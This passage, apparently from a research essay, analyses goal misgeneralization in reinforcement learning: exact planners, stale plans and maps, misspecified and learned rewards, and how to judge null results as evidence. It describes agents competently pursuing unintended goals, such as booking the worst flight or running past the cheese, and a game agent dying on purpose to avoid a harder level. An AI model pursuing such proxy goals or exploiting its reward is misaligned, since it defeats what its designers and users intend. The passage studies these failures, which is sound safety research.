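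In the earlier example, the planner started from outdated values, but new sweeps corrected them. Here the planner runs no new sweeps, so the old policy stays the same.

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward and a path that looks more like the work of an agent than of a device. The reward is clearly low, but the corridor is too short to test the second condition, because "always step right" describes the walk as simply as "go to cell 4" does. Their 20 × 20 gridworld is large enough to test it. A stored exact policy for the old goal would produce the same paths there that they labelled as goal misgeneralization and that their test classified as an agent's. The stored plan therefore meets the behavioural definition.

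If the researcher had instead saved only the moves from cell 2, "right, right", following them from cell 1 would lead to cell 3, one step short of the cheese even if nobody had moved it. That would be a capability failure, much like the memorized routes in the gridworld.

Storing plans is not a mistake in itself. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes a long-established method in which engineers prepare a separate controller for each of several known conditions, and the system switches between them. In the corridor, a program with two saved policies, one for each position of the cheese, would always earn the maximum reward as long as it picked the right one.

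### An old map

Suppose the planner recalculates before every step, but its map still shows the cheese in cell 4. It gets the old values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, goes right from cell 2, recalculates in cell 3, and goes right again. It predicted a return of 0.9 but earns 0.

The planner with an old map takes the same path and gets the same reward as the one with a stored plan, so a behavioural test can't distinguish them. Recalculating once on the correct map fixes the stored plan, but a planner with an old map can get the same wrong answer however many times it recalculates. The notation in *AdaReP* (2026), a paper on when to reuse a plan and when to make a new one, covers both problems by separating the real system's parameters from the ones used for planning and recording when the program last made a plan.

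Both failures also meet the three behavioural conditions in Shah and colleagues' definition. The agent's behaviour is inconsistent with getting the cheese and consistent with going to cell 4. The agent is capable of getting the cheese, since it would do so as soon as someone gave it the right map and let it recalculate. Correcting one cell of a map is at least as quick as changing the weights in Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example.

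This case differs from goal misgeneralization only in lacking a selection step. The planner calculated the plan from a map, and nobody chose either one for its score on training data.

The stored plan comes close to being a learned policy, since the old corridor could be seen as a training set with one level, where value iteration selected the policy for its high value. But value iteration took the position of the cheese as given, so it did not have to infer a rule for other corridors, such as "go to the cheese" or "go right". The researcher assumed that the policy would work elsewhere.

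### When the rules of movement change

Bertsekas also gives an example in which the goal stays the same but the effect of an action changes. A controller pushes a quantity x towards 0. A push of size u changes x by b × u, and each step adds a penalty of x² + ru², which grows with both the distance from 0 and the size of the push. With b = 2 and r = 0.5, the best policy is to push by about −0.45x.

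If b rises to 4, each push has twice the effect and the old policy overshoots. By Bertsekas's formulas, its total cost is about 3.03x², where x is the starting distance, compared with about 1.03x² for the best policy for the new b. The controller can recover without a full recalculation. If it looks one step ahead with the new b and uses the old policy only to estimate the costs after that, the total also falls to about 1.03x².

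If b rises to 5, the old policy multiplies x by about −1.25 at every step, so x swings further and further from 0. This is a capability failure, because the controller no longer seems to pursue any goal competently. An outdated plan looks most like goal misgeneralization when the goal has moved but the agent's actions still work the same way.

The stored plan and the old map both lead to the policy Plan(M_old, R_old). That policy is optimal for the old corridor, but the proof doesn't cover any other corridor. The guarantee against goal misgeneralization therefore applies only when the planner computes a new plan using the true model and reward for its current situation. Using value iteration or tree search doesn't ensure this, so reporting that a study used an exact planner isn't enough to show that the guarantee holds.

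### The wrong reward

A planner can also have an up-to-date map but a badly written reward. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for entering cell 4 but meant to reward reaching the cheese. With the cheese in cell 0, the planner goes right from cell 2 and earns 0.9 on the reward as written, the most any policy could earn. A misgeneralizing system, by contrast, scores badly on the reward function it was trained on, as the CoinRun agent did.

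Shah and colleagues describe the difference using three kinds of objective from earlier work. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they write down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. In the corridor with the badly written reward, the ideal objective is "reach the cheese" and the design objective is "enter cell 4". In goal misgeneralization, the ideal and design objectives agree, and the revealed objective differs from both. The revealed objective also differs when a planner uses a stored plan or an old map, which is one reason these cases are easy to mistake for goal misgeneralization.

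*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an example of a wrongly specified reward. In the video game Road Runner, the player flees from a pursuer. Saunders and colleagues (2017) found that their agent got itself killed at the end of the first level and so avoided the harder second level. The designers presumably wanted it to survive and move on, but the reward function made dying the better choice.

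A mistake like this shows up during training. A reward that works in every situation the designer considered but fails in a new one is harder to notice. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer wrote the reward for a map of dirt and grass, but the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares.

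In simplified form, the reward for a path is a weighted count of the squares it crosses:

reward = w_target × n_target + w_dirt × n_dirt + w_grass × n_grass + w_lava × n_lava

Here n is the number of squares of each type on the path, and w is the weight the designer gives to that type. On a map without lava, n_lava is always 0, so the weight on lava has no effect on the robot's behaviour. A designer who hasn't thought about lava may leave its weight at 0. On a map with lava, a robot that plans directly with this reward will then drive through the lava if that is the quickest way to the target.

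This failure looks a lot like goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The robot does well on the original map, and on the new map it competently does the wrong thing. But it still scores well on the reward as written. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) likewise treats the designer as the one who makes the mistake in such cases, not the agent. (The diagnosis changes if the designer tries several rewards in test runs and keeps the one that works best, because the reward is then a learned component.)

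Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. Their program assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward on the training map)

The average is over the paths a robot would take if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Since the training map has no lava, the designer's choice of reward is equally likely whatever the true weight on lava is. The program therefore considers many possible weights and plans for the worst of them. For instance, crossing three squares of lava adds 0 to the total reward if the weight is 0, but subtracts 15 if it is −5, so the robot goes around.

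In the simpler versions of the task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot using this method reliably avoided the lava. But the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold.

### Ties between good plans

Sometimes the map and the reward contain no errors, but several plans are equally good and the planner picks one that the designers dislike. Suppose a robot starts in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and gets a reward when it reaches the bottom right. There are six shortest paths, each with two moves right and two moves down, and four of them cross the centre square, where someone has planted flowers.

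The reward function has no term for flowers, so all six paths have the same value. A planner that chooses among them at random will trample the flowers two times in three. One that always tries "right" before "down" will never touch the flowers, but only because the programmer happened to list the actions in that order.

The planner made no mistake under its reward function, because its regret is 0 whichever path it takes. If the designers care about the flowers, their reward function is incomplete. A penalty of 0.01 for entering the centre square would break the tie and make the planner go around the edge.

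Ties can also make an exact planner look as if it has learned a habit. If there is cheese at both ends of the corridor, going left and going right from cell 2 are each worth 0.9. A program that lists "right" first will go right every time, and an observer could mistake this for a goal left over from earlier corridors. Starting the agent in cell 1 distinguishes the two, because going left is now worth 1 and going right is worth 0.81. An exact planner will go left, while a policy that had learned to go right would still go right.

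### Finding the faulty input

Everitt and Hutter recommend a general method for tracing such problems. They draw a diagram of everything that influences an agent's behaviour, and ask of each function in it whether someone could have specified it wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether anything could change it later. For a planner that goes to the wrong place, a shorter list will usually do:

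1. Which input was false? The candidates are the model, the reward and any stored plan.
2. Who or what chose that input?
3. On what data? If the choice depended on scores in training situations, the system has a learned component, and goal misgeneralization is possible after all.

The CoinRun agent is included for comparison:

| Case | What was wrong | Who or what chose it | On what data |
|---|---|---|---|
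| Stored plan | The plan was for another corridor | The researcher who reused it | None; the planner calculated it from the old map |
| Old map | The position of the cheese | Whoever supplied the map | An observation that was once correct |
| Badly written reward | The reward function | The designer | None, or the situations the designer had in mind |
| Tie | Nothing false, but the reward was incomplete | The designer chose the reward, and a tie-breaking rule chose the plan | None |
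| CoinRun agent | The learned policy | The training algorithm | Rewards from 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right |

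## What a failure to reproduce is worth as evidence

When an exact planner goes to the coin in every level, we learn nothing about whether goal misgeneralization requires a neural network, because the planner would go to the coin either way. The same result from a system that learns from data can be evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong it is.

### Two kinds of null result

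A null result is a failure to find an effect. How far it should change our minds depends on how probable it was under each hypothesis. In this case, the network hypothesis is that goal misgeneralization needs a neural network, and the learning hypothesis is that any procedure that learns from ambiguous data can produce it. By Bayes' rule,

P(network | null) / P(learning | null) = [ P(network) / P(learning) ] × [ P(null | network) / P(null | learning) ]

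The left-hand side is the odds after the test. The first bracket is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the network hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the learning hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

An exact planner with a known world model has zero regret in every level, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and so is their ratio. Anyone who gave the network hypothesis a probability of 0.5 beforehand should still give it 0.5 afterwards. Testing 1,000 levels doesn't change this, since the product of 1,000 ratios of 1 is still 1. If the code had a 2% chance of containing a bug that sent the planner past the coin, both probabilities would be 0.98 and the ratio would still be 1.

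The planner's success is a definitional null result, meaning the test was certain to find no effect because the system lacks what the effect requires. A null result is informative only if the test could have found the effect.

A learner without a neural network could provide an informative one. Suppose it trains on levels with the coin at the far right and then faces levels with the coin elsewhere. If the failure needs a network, the learner will probably not show it, so let the probability of a null be 0.95. If the failure doesn't need a network, a null is still possible, perhaps because this learner has an inductive bias towards coins, so let the probability be 0.3. These figures are invented for illustration. They give the following results, starting from a probability of 0.5 for the network hypothesis:

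| Result | Probability if the failure needs a network | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the network hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner goes to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Non-neural learner goes to the coin | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Non-neural learner runs past the coin | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With these figures, seeing the failure would change the odds by a factor of 14, but not seeing it would change them by a factor of only about 3. This is because a learner could go to the coin for several reasons even if the learning hypothesis is true, whereas a non-neural learner that runs past the coin would be hard to explain if the network hypothesis is true.

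If a second, unrelated learner also went to the coin, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 10, and the probability of the network hypothesis would rise to 0.91. Testing a second planner instead would leave that probability at 0.5.

### Could the result have counted against the claim?

People can reasonably disagree about the probabilities in such a calculation, but two other accounts of evidence lead to the same conclusion about the planner without assigning a prior probability to either hypothesis.

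Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which any outcome would be evidence about an earlier claim, rejecting the common view that it means repeating the earlier study's procedure. A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it, and one that disagrees must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Nosek and Errington note that many studies can only raise confidence, and call these generalizability tests, because people treat a failure as at most a limit on where the claim holds.

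The experiments by Langosco and colleagues support the claim that a trained agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Whether a planner goes to the coin or runs past it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in this claim, which is about trained agents. If the planner does run past the coin, the likely cause is a bug or a wrong input. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (2021) makes the related point that a claim should ideally specify its boundary conditions and so what a valid test would sample from, which in this case is trained agents.

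The reason for excluding the planner can be given before the first run, and it applies whatever the planner does. The exclusion therefore avoids a problem Nosek and Errington warn about, in which people decide whether a study was a replication after seeing its outcome and can then dismiss any outcome they dislike.

Some failed replications are valuable even though they tested something else. Otto Loewi showed that a nerve in frogs releases a chemical that inhibits the heart, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including some of his own, failed. As Nosek and Errington recount, Loewi had first used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, in which the effect is much harder to demonstrate. Researchers had not known that the season mattered, so they learned something about the effect by explaining the failures. We cannot make such a discovery about the planner, because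 we already know why it succeeds.

According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a claim only if they fit it and there is a high probability that they would have fit it less well had it been false. The planner's success fits the claim that goal misgeneralization needs a neural network, but the planner would have succeeded even if that claim were false. The test therefore had no chance of exposing the error, and its severity is zero. With the invented figures above, testing the non-neural learner would have exposed the error with probability 0.7, which makes that test moderately severe.

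Mayo doesn't think that likelihood ratios are enough on their own. One reason is that they can hide selective reporting. Suppose a researcher tries five non-neural learners and reports only one that went to the coin. The ratio for that learner is still 3.2. But if the network hypothesis is false and the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one learner goes to the coin is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The procedure as a whole had only a 17% chance of exposing the error. (A Bayesian who knew about the other four learners would take them into account too.)

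Mayo's other reason is that the two hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. Perhaps goal misgeneralization depends on learning from images, whether or not the learner is a neural network. If so, a non-neural learner that received the coin's coordinates might go to the coin because it had no images to misread, and the ratio would wrongly favor the network hypothesis. These disagreements matter for learners, but the planner provides no evidence on either approach.

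### Which variations make a finding robust

Scientists often trust a finding more when they get it in several different ways. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that the added support depends on how the methods differ. A new test adds support if it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier tests did not rule out.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Pollen from other plants jiggled too, which ruled out a cause peculiar to that plant. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also jiggled, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were alike in most respects, but each eliminated a different rival to the explanation later accepted, that invisible movements in the liquid push the particles around.

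In Schupbach's notation, H is the favoured explanation, H′ the rival, E the earlier results and Rₙ the event that the new test finds the effect again. A discriminating test satisfies

P(Rₙ | H, E) ≈ 1 and P(Rₙ | H′, E) ≈ 0

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this kind of test when they repeated the experiment in which Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent might have preferred the gem because it was easier to see. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

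They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, and most strongly preferred the gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents received red, green and blue as separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to detect the goal through a particular channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Their first experiment could have failed to reproduce the original result, but it succeeded, and the later ones improved the explanation.

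All of these agents were neural networks, though, as were the 298 agents in the study by Brown and Young and those trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The finding has held up across different games, mazes and training methods, but the network hypothesis and the learning hypothesis both predict this. A non-neural learner that ran past the coin would support the learning hypothesis over the network hypothesis. By Schupbach's analysis, eliminating a rival strengthens the favoured explanation more when the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well. The network hypothesis fits these experiments very well, so eliminating it would greatly strengthen the case for the learning hypothesis.

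Testing an exact planner doesn't help us decide between the two hypotheses, since under both we would expect it to go to the coin. In other cases, the absence of an effect can be informative. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped membranes inside bacteria, which scientists called mesosomes. The membranes appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample. Scientists would have expected a natural part of the cell to appear with the other methods too, so they concluded that the preparation had created the membranes. Failing to find goal misgeneralization in an exact planner is more like failing to find mesosomes on a slide without any bacteria.

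### Positive controls

Even when the system under test is a learner, a null result may come from a flaw in the test. For example, the coin might lie on the path to the end wall, so an agent running right would collect it anyway.

Drug trials have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected its effect. The second possibility is serious because drugs known to work for conditions such as depression and anxiety do not reliably beat a placebo, even in well-controlled trials.

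One solution is to give a third group of patients an established drug. This group is a positive control, a condition known to produce the effect, which researchers include to check that the test can detect it. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the researchers have good reason to blame the new drug rather than the trial.

A trial meant to show that a drug lacks a particular side effect is an even closer parallel. According to the FDA guideline, researchers can interpret a null result only if they know they would have observed the side effect had the drug caused it. Such a trial should usually include another drug that does cause the side effect, although a good record of detecting side effects in similar trials is sometimes enough.

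A positive control for goal misgeneralization is a neural network trained and tested on the same levels as the non-neural learner. If the network runs past the coin and the other learner collects it, the levels can reveal the failure. If both collect it, the null result is much weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues checked their behavioural test in a similar way, by applying it to paths they had constructed to misgeneralize.

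A positive control has to produce the effect reliably, and a neural network may not. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, changing only the random seed sometimes changed an agent's preference, so a single network would be a poor control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training produced goal misgeneralization in two of their games until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing situations, while in the third game 1% was enough to prevent it. A network trained with 2% of its levels as distinguishing situations would therefore work as a control in the first two games but not in the third.

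A positive control can show that an experiment is able to detect goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't make the planner's null result informative, because the planner could not have misgeneralized. Similarly, if a researcher tests a skin cream on a mannequin and sees no rash, that isn't evidence that the cream is harmless, because a mannequin can't get a rash. Giving human volunteers another cream that causes a rash in all of them would only show that the researcher can recognise one.

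### The planner as a control condition

One objection is that we do learn something from the planner, namely that goal misgeneralization requires learning. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* (2023) defends the view that replications are always beneficial because they provide additional evidence whatever the outcome. Some replications also test the limits of an effect, and the planner result might seem to show one.

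The limit follows from the definitions, so nobody needs to run a planner to find it. Comparing the planner with the CoinRun agent also doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Unlike the agent, the planner has no neural network or training data, has a true model and a true reward, and calculates exactly. If we didn't already know why it succeeded, we couldn't tell which of these differences was responsible. The absence of training isn't enough on its own, since an untrained planner with an outdated map can still go to the wrong place.

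The planner is still useful as a control because it shows which levels can be solved. An agent that never reaches a coin behind solid walls has not misgeneralized. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that some of their test levels were unsolvable, so they used the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest that could be expected. An exact planner would give the true maximum for each level. If it could reach the goal in only 236 of 256 levels, for instance, a learner that also reached it in 236 would have reached every goal that was reachable.

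Running the planner also tests the reward function. Suppose a programmer may have mistakenly rewarded reaching the wall. The planner will run past a displaced coin if the reward contains this mistake and collect the coin if the reward is correct. The likelihood ratio is very large, because the planner's behaviour is almost certain under one hypothesis and almost impossible under the other. The same 1,000 runs are therefore strong evidence about the reward, even though they are no evidence about neural networks. If the planner collects the coin but a learner trained on the same reward runs past it, the researcher can rule out this mistake as the cause.

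No published study appears to report an exact planner's success as a failed reproduction of goal misgeneralization. The nearest published use of an exact solver is to measure a trained agent's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that give an agent more practice on levels where its regret is high. To calculate regret, they needed the highest possible score in each level, which they either computed exactly with a graph algorithm or estimated from the agent's best score there so far.

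The estimate worked poorly in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys but only 3 chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by chance, and its best score so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible score. The more flexible of the two methods did worse than standard training when it used this estimate, but with the exact solver it resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games, even when distinguishing levels were very rare in training, as long as there were some.

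### Future systems with a true model and goal

The argument implies that a future AI system cannot misgeneralize its goal if it computes its actions exactly from a true model of its situation and a true statement of the intended goal. This holds however capable the system is and however unfamiliar the situation.

Whether anyone can build an exact planner with a known world model for open-ended tasks is a separate empirical question. A planner's success in a maze does little to answer it, because the researcher wrote the maze's rules and can give them to the planner. To run a company the same way, a planner would need the true rules for how customers and competitors behave and a reward function that covers everything the owners care about. Designers who can't write these down may have to learn them from data, and then goal misgeneralization is no longer ruled out.

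## Exact planning towards a learned goal

When designers can't write down a reward function, they can have a program learn one from examples and give the result to an exact planner. The planner still has the true transition rules and still finds the best action for whatever reward it receives. But the reward is now a learned component, which is enough to bring goal misgeneralization back in full. In the notation used earlier, the policy is

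π = Plan(M, R̂), where R̂ = Learn(D, B)

M is the true model of the current situation, and R̂ is the reward function that a learner with inductive bias B derived from training data D. The zero-regret argument no longer applies because the planner maximizes R̂ rather than the true reward.

### Booking the worst flight

In Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example, an assistant chooses flights for a user called Alice. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether any of it is at night (1 for yes, 0 for no), and scores it with three weights:

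score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

Alice's weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant isn't given these weights, so it searches for weights that predict her past choices, then books the new flight with the highest score. It compares every flight on the list, so the maximization is exact, and it uses no neural network.

The assistant has seen Alice make two choices. Each time she picked one flight and turned down two, which gives four constraints:

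7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 4θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night

7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 8θ_cost + θ_stops

8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 5θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night

8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 7θ_cost + θ_stops

Each line has the score of the flight she picked on the left and the score of one she turned down on the right. The first and third lines both simplify to θ_stops ≤ 3θ_cost. The other two simplify to θ_stops ≤ θ_night − θ_cost and θ_stops ≤ θ_night + θ_cost.

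Alice's weights satisfy all of these, but so do (1, −5, 2), which would mean that she likes expensive flights and night flights. In Shah and colleagues' example, the assistant happens to learn these weights. The table shows the flights in the constraints, followed by three invented flights for a new booking:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
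|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, picked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Choice 1, turned down | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Choice 1, turned down | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Choice 2, picked | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Choice 2, turned down | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Choice 2, turned down | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New flight A | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New flight B | 3 | 0 | Yes | −6 | 5 |
| New flight C | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

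Both sets of weights predict both of Alice's choices, because each time she picked the only non-stop flight. When all the new flights are non-stop, the assistant books flight C, the worst of the three for Alice. It also books the worst flight in Shah and colleagues' test. This meets their definition of goal misgeneralization, because the assistant competently pursued a different goal but could have booked the right flight if someone had changed three numbers.

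The assistant could easily learn the wrong weight on cost from Alice's choices. If each weight can be any whole number from −5 to 5, 262 of the 1,331 possible combinations fit her choices (counting ties as a fit). Of these, 184 (70%) have a positive weight on cost, and all 184 lead the assistant to book flight C. Alice twice paid 3 more to avoid a stop, which rules out many of the combinations in which she dislikes paying. The share would be different for a learner that started by assuming people prefer cheap flights.

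If the assistant had seen Alice pick flight A over flight C even once, it would also have had the constraint θ_night ≤ −6θ_cost, which rules out the learned weights (1, −5, 2). Seeing her repeat the two choices it had already seen, however many times, would not have added a constraint.

### Cheese or the right-hand end

The same thing can happen over several steps. In the five-cell corridor, suppose a learner predicts the reward for entering a cell from two features, "cheese here" and "right end":

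R̂ = w_cheese × (cheese here) + w_right × (right end)

In training, the cheese is always in cell 4, so both features are 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The true reward for entering cell 4 is 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2).

Many learning methods are biased towards small weights. Of all the pairs that add up to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.5, while the correct pair (1, 0) has a sum of 1. A simple learner that starts with both weights at 0 and gradually raises them to reduce its error will also end at (0.5, 0.5), because the two features always appear together and so their weights rise equally.

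If the cheese is now in cell 0 and an exact planner uses these weights, entering either end of the corridor appears to be worth 0.5. From cell 3, going right appears to be worth 0.5 and going left 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405, so the planner goes right and earns 0, while the best policy would have earned 0.81. From cell 2, both directions appear to be worth 0.45, so the planner could go either way. From cell 1, it goes left and gets the cheese, so anyone who tested it only from there would think it had learned the right goal.

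The planner goes left from cell 3 only if 0.81 × w_cheese is greater than w_right, which requires a weight on cheese above about 0.552. It goes right from cell 1 if the weight on cheese is below about 0.448.

| Weight on cheese | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.552 | Left, to the cheese | Left, to the cheese | Left, to the cheese |
| Exactly 0.5 | Left, to the cheese | Tie | Right, earning 0 |
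| Below 0.448 | Right, earning 0 | Right, earning 0 | Right, earning 0 |

The learned reward doesn't have to be exactly right, since any weight on cheese above 0.552 leads to perfect behaviour. But nothing in the training data favours those weights. One training corridor with the cheese in cell 0 would fix the weight on cheese at 1, leaving 0 for the right end, because entering that cell would give a reward of 1.

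### Better planning towards the wrong place

An exact planner always pursues the reward it receives competently. An error in a learned reward may not change the best action, but if it does, the planner will competently carry out the wrong one. From cell 3, the planner with weights (0.5, 0.5) earns 0. An agent that flipped a coin at every step would earn about 0.17 on average, because it would sometimes reach the cheese.

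*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned reward model. Improving its model of the world would probably make it more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the paper argues, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An exact planner with the true transition rules is the limiting case of this improvement.

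A contrived version of the corridor shows the effect. Suppose the learned weights are (0.2, 0.8), so the planner aims for the right end from every cell, but its model has left and right swapped. From cell 3 it plans to go right but moves left, then replans and repeats the mistake until it reaches the cheese and earns 0.81. With a corrected model, it goes right and earns 0.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) suggests treating learned rewards as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimize. An exact planner has no other source of guidance, so it treats the learned reward as a specification and optimizes it completely.

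### What behaviour reveals about a reward

The flight-booking assistant faces a small case of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this, only one of which leads to goal misgeneralization.

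They call one reason *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes what an optimal agent does, and in their setting, where the agent collects rewards forever, neither does adding the same amount to every reward. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in four states lead to the same behaviour in any environment. This ambiguity is harmless to a planner. Doubling all of Alice's weights would never change a booking. (A reward that is the same in every state also fits any behaviour, but a learner can exclude it by assuming that the agent prefers something.)

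The other reason is *experimental unidentifiability*, in which two rewards explain the behaviour in the observed environments but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y must be rewarding, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare.

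Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition rules needs few environments to identify an agent's reward function. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

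That result assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the experimenter can see what it would do in every state. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to be able to choose any environment, so they also study experimenters who can only choose from a fixed set. If no environment in the set distinguishes two rewards, the experimenter still can't tell which one the agent is optimizing.

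A learned reward can therefore pass every test in its training environment and still be unsafe to plan with in another. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), even studies that used several environments had mostly aimed to mimic optimal behaviour in those environments rather than generalize to new tasks.

### Designers who tune rewards

A person can also be the learner. Designers often write a reward function, watch what an agent does with it in a few test environments, and change the numbers until they like the result. The designer has then selected the final reward function for doing well in those tests, even though it looks handwritten. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications on self-driving whose authors described their process, and all eight had used some version of this trial and error.

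Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design rewards, giving each an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each expert chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

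Booth and colleagues used value iteration with the true transition rules to calculate the best policy for each expert's reward. They then compared its performance with that of the best policy for the real objective. Using value iteration rules out the learning algorithm as a cause of failure. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to the right performance. In opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did. At least 11 experts had therefore written a reward that worked in the easier layouts but not in the hardest ones.

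One expert gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. These rewards work when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. The opposite corners of the smaller grid can be 9 steps apart, so the agent has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without becoming thirsty, whereas staying at the water yields 0.5 on most steps.

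Some of these experts may not have seen the layouts in which their rewards failed. For each new agent, the program placed the food and water at random in one of 12 possible layouts, and the experts tried an average of only 4.1 different rewards. But Booth and colleagues mainly blame a mistake in reasoning. Most experts ranked the four conditions by how good they were, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. The study doesn't show how many failures came from each cause.

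Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their rewards to a learning algorithm. These experts had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. Some rewards are easier to learn from than others, but an exact planner doesn't need to learn from rewards, so it would avoid this particular problem.

Testing a reward only in the most difficult environments may miss some of its flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses environments for a designer to check. In simulations, it recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A standard measure would have rated it as easy, but the reward being tested caused a crash there.

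### Planning with several possible rewards

Inverse reward design addresses the same ambiguity. It keeps a robot out of lava by treating the written reward as evidence of the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this inference by treating the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations on the training map, which turns the problem into a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They assume more demonstrations when they trust the designer more.

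One of their experiments closely resembles the corridor. The robot has two sensors, and each reports whether a square is grass, dirt or the target. The sensors always agree on the training map, so the designer's reward could rely on either one. On the test map, one sensor reads some squares as the target while the other reads them as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive to these squares if they are closer, but a robot that plans for the worst of all the rewards that fit the training map goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

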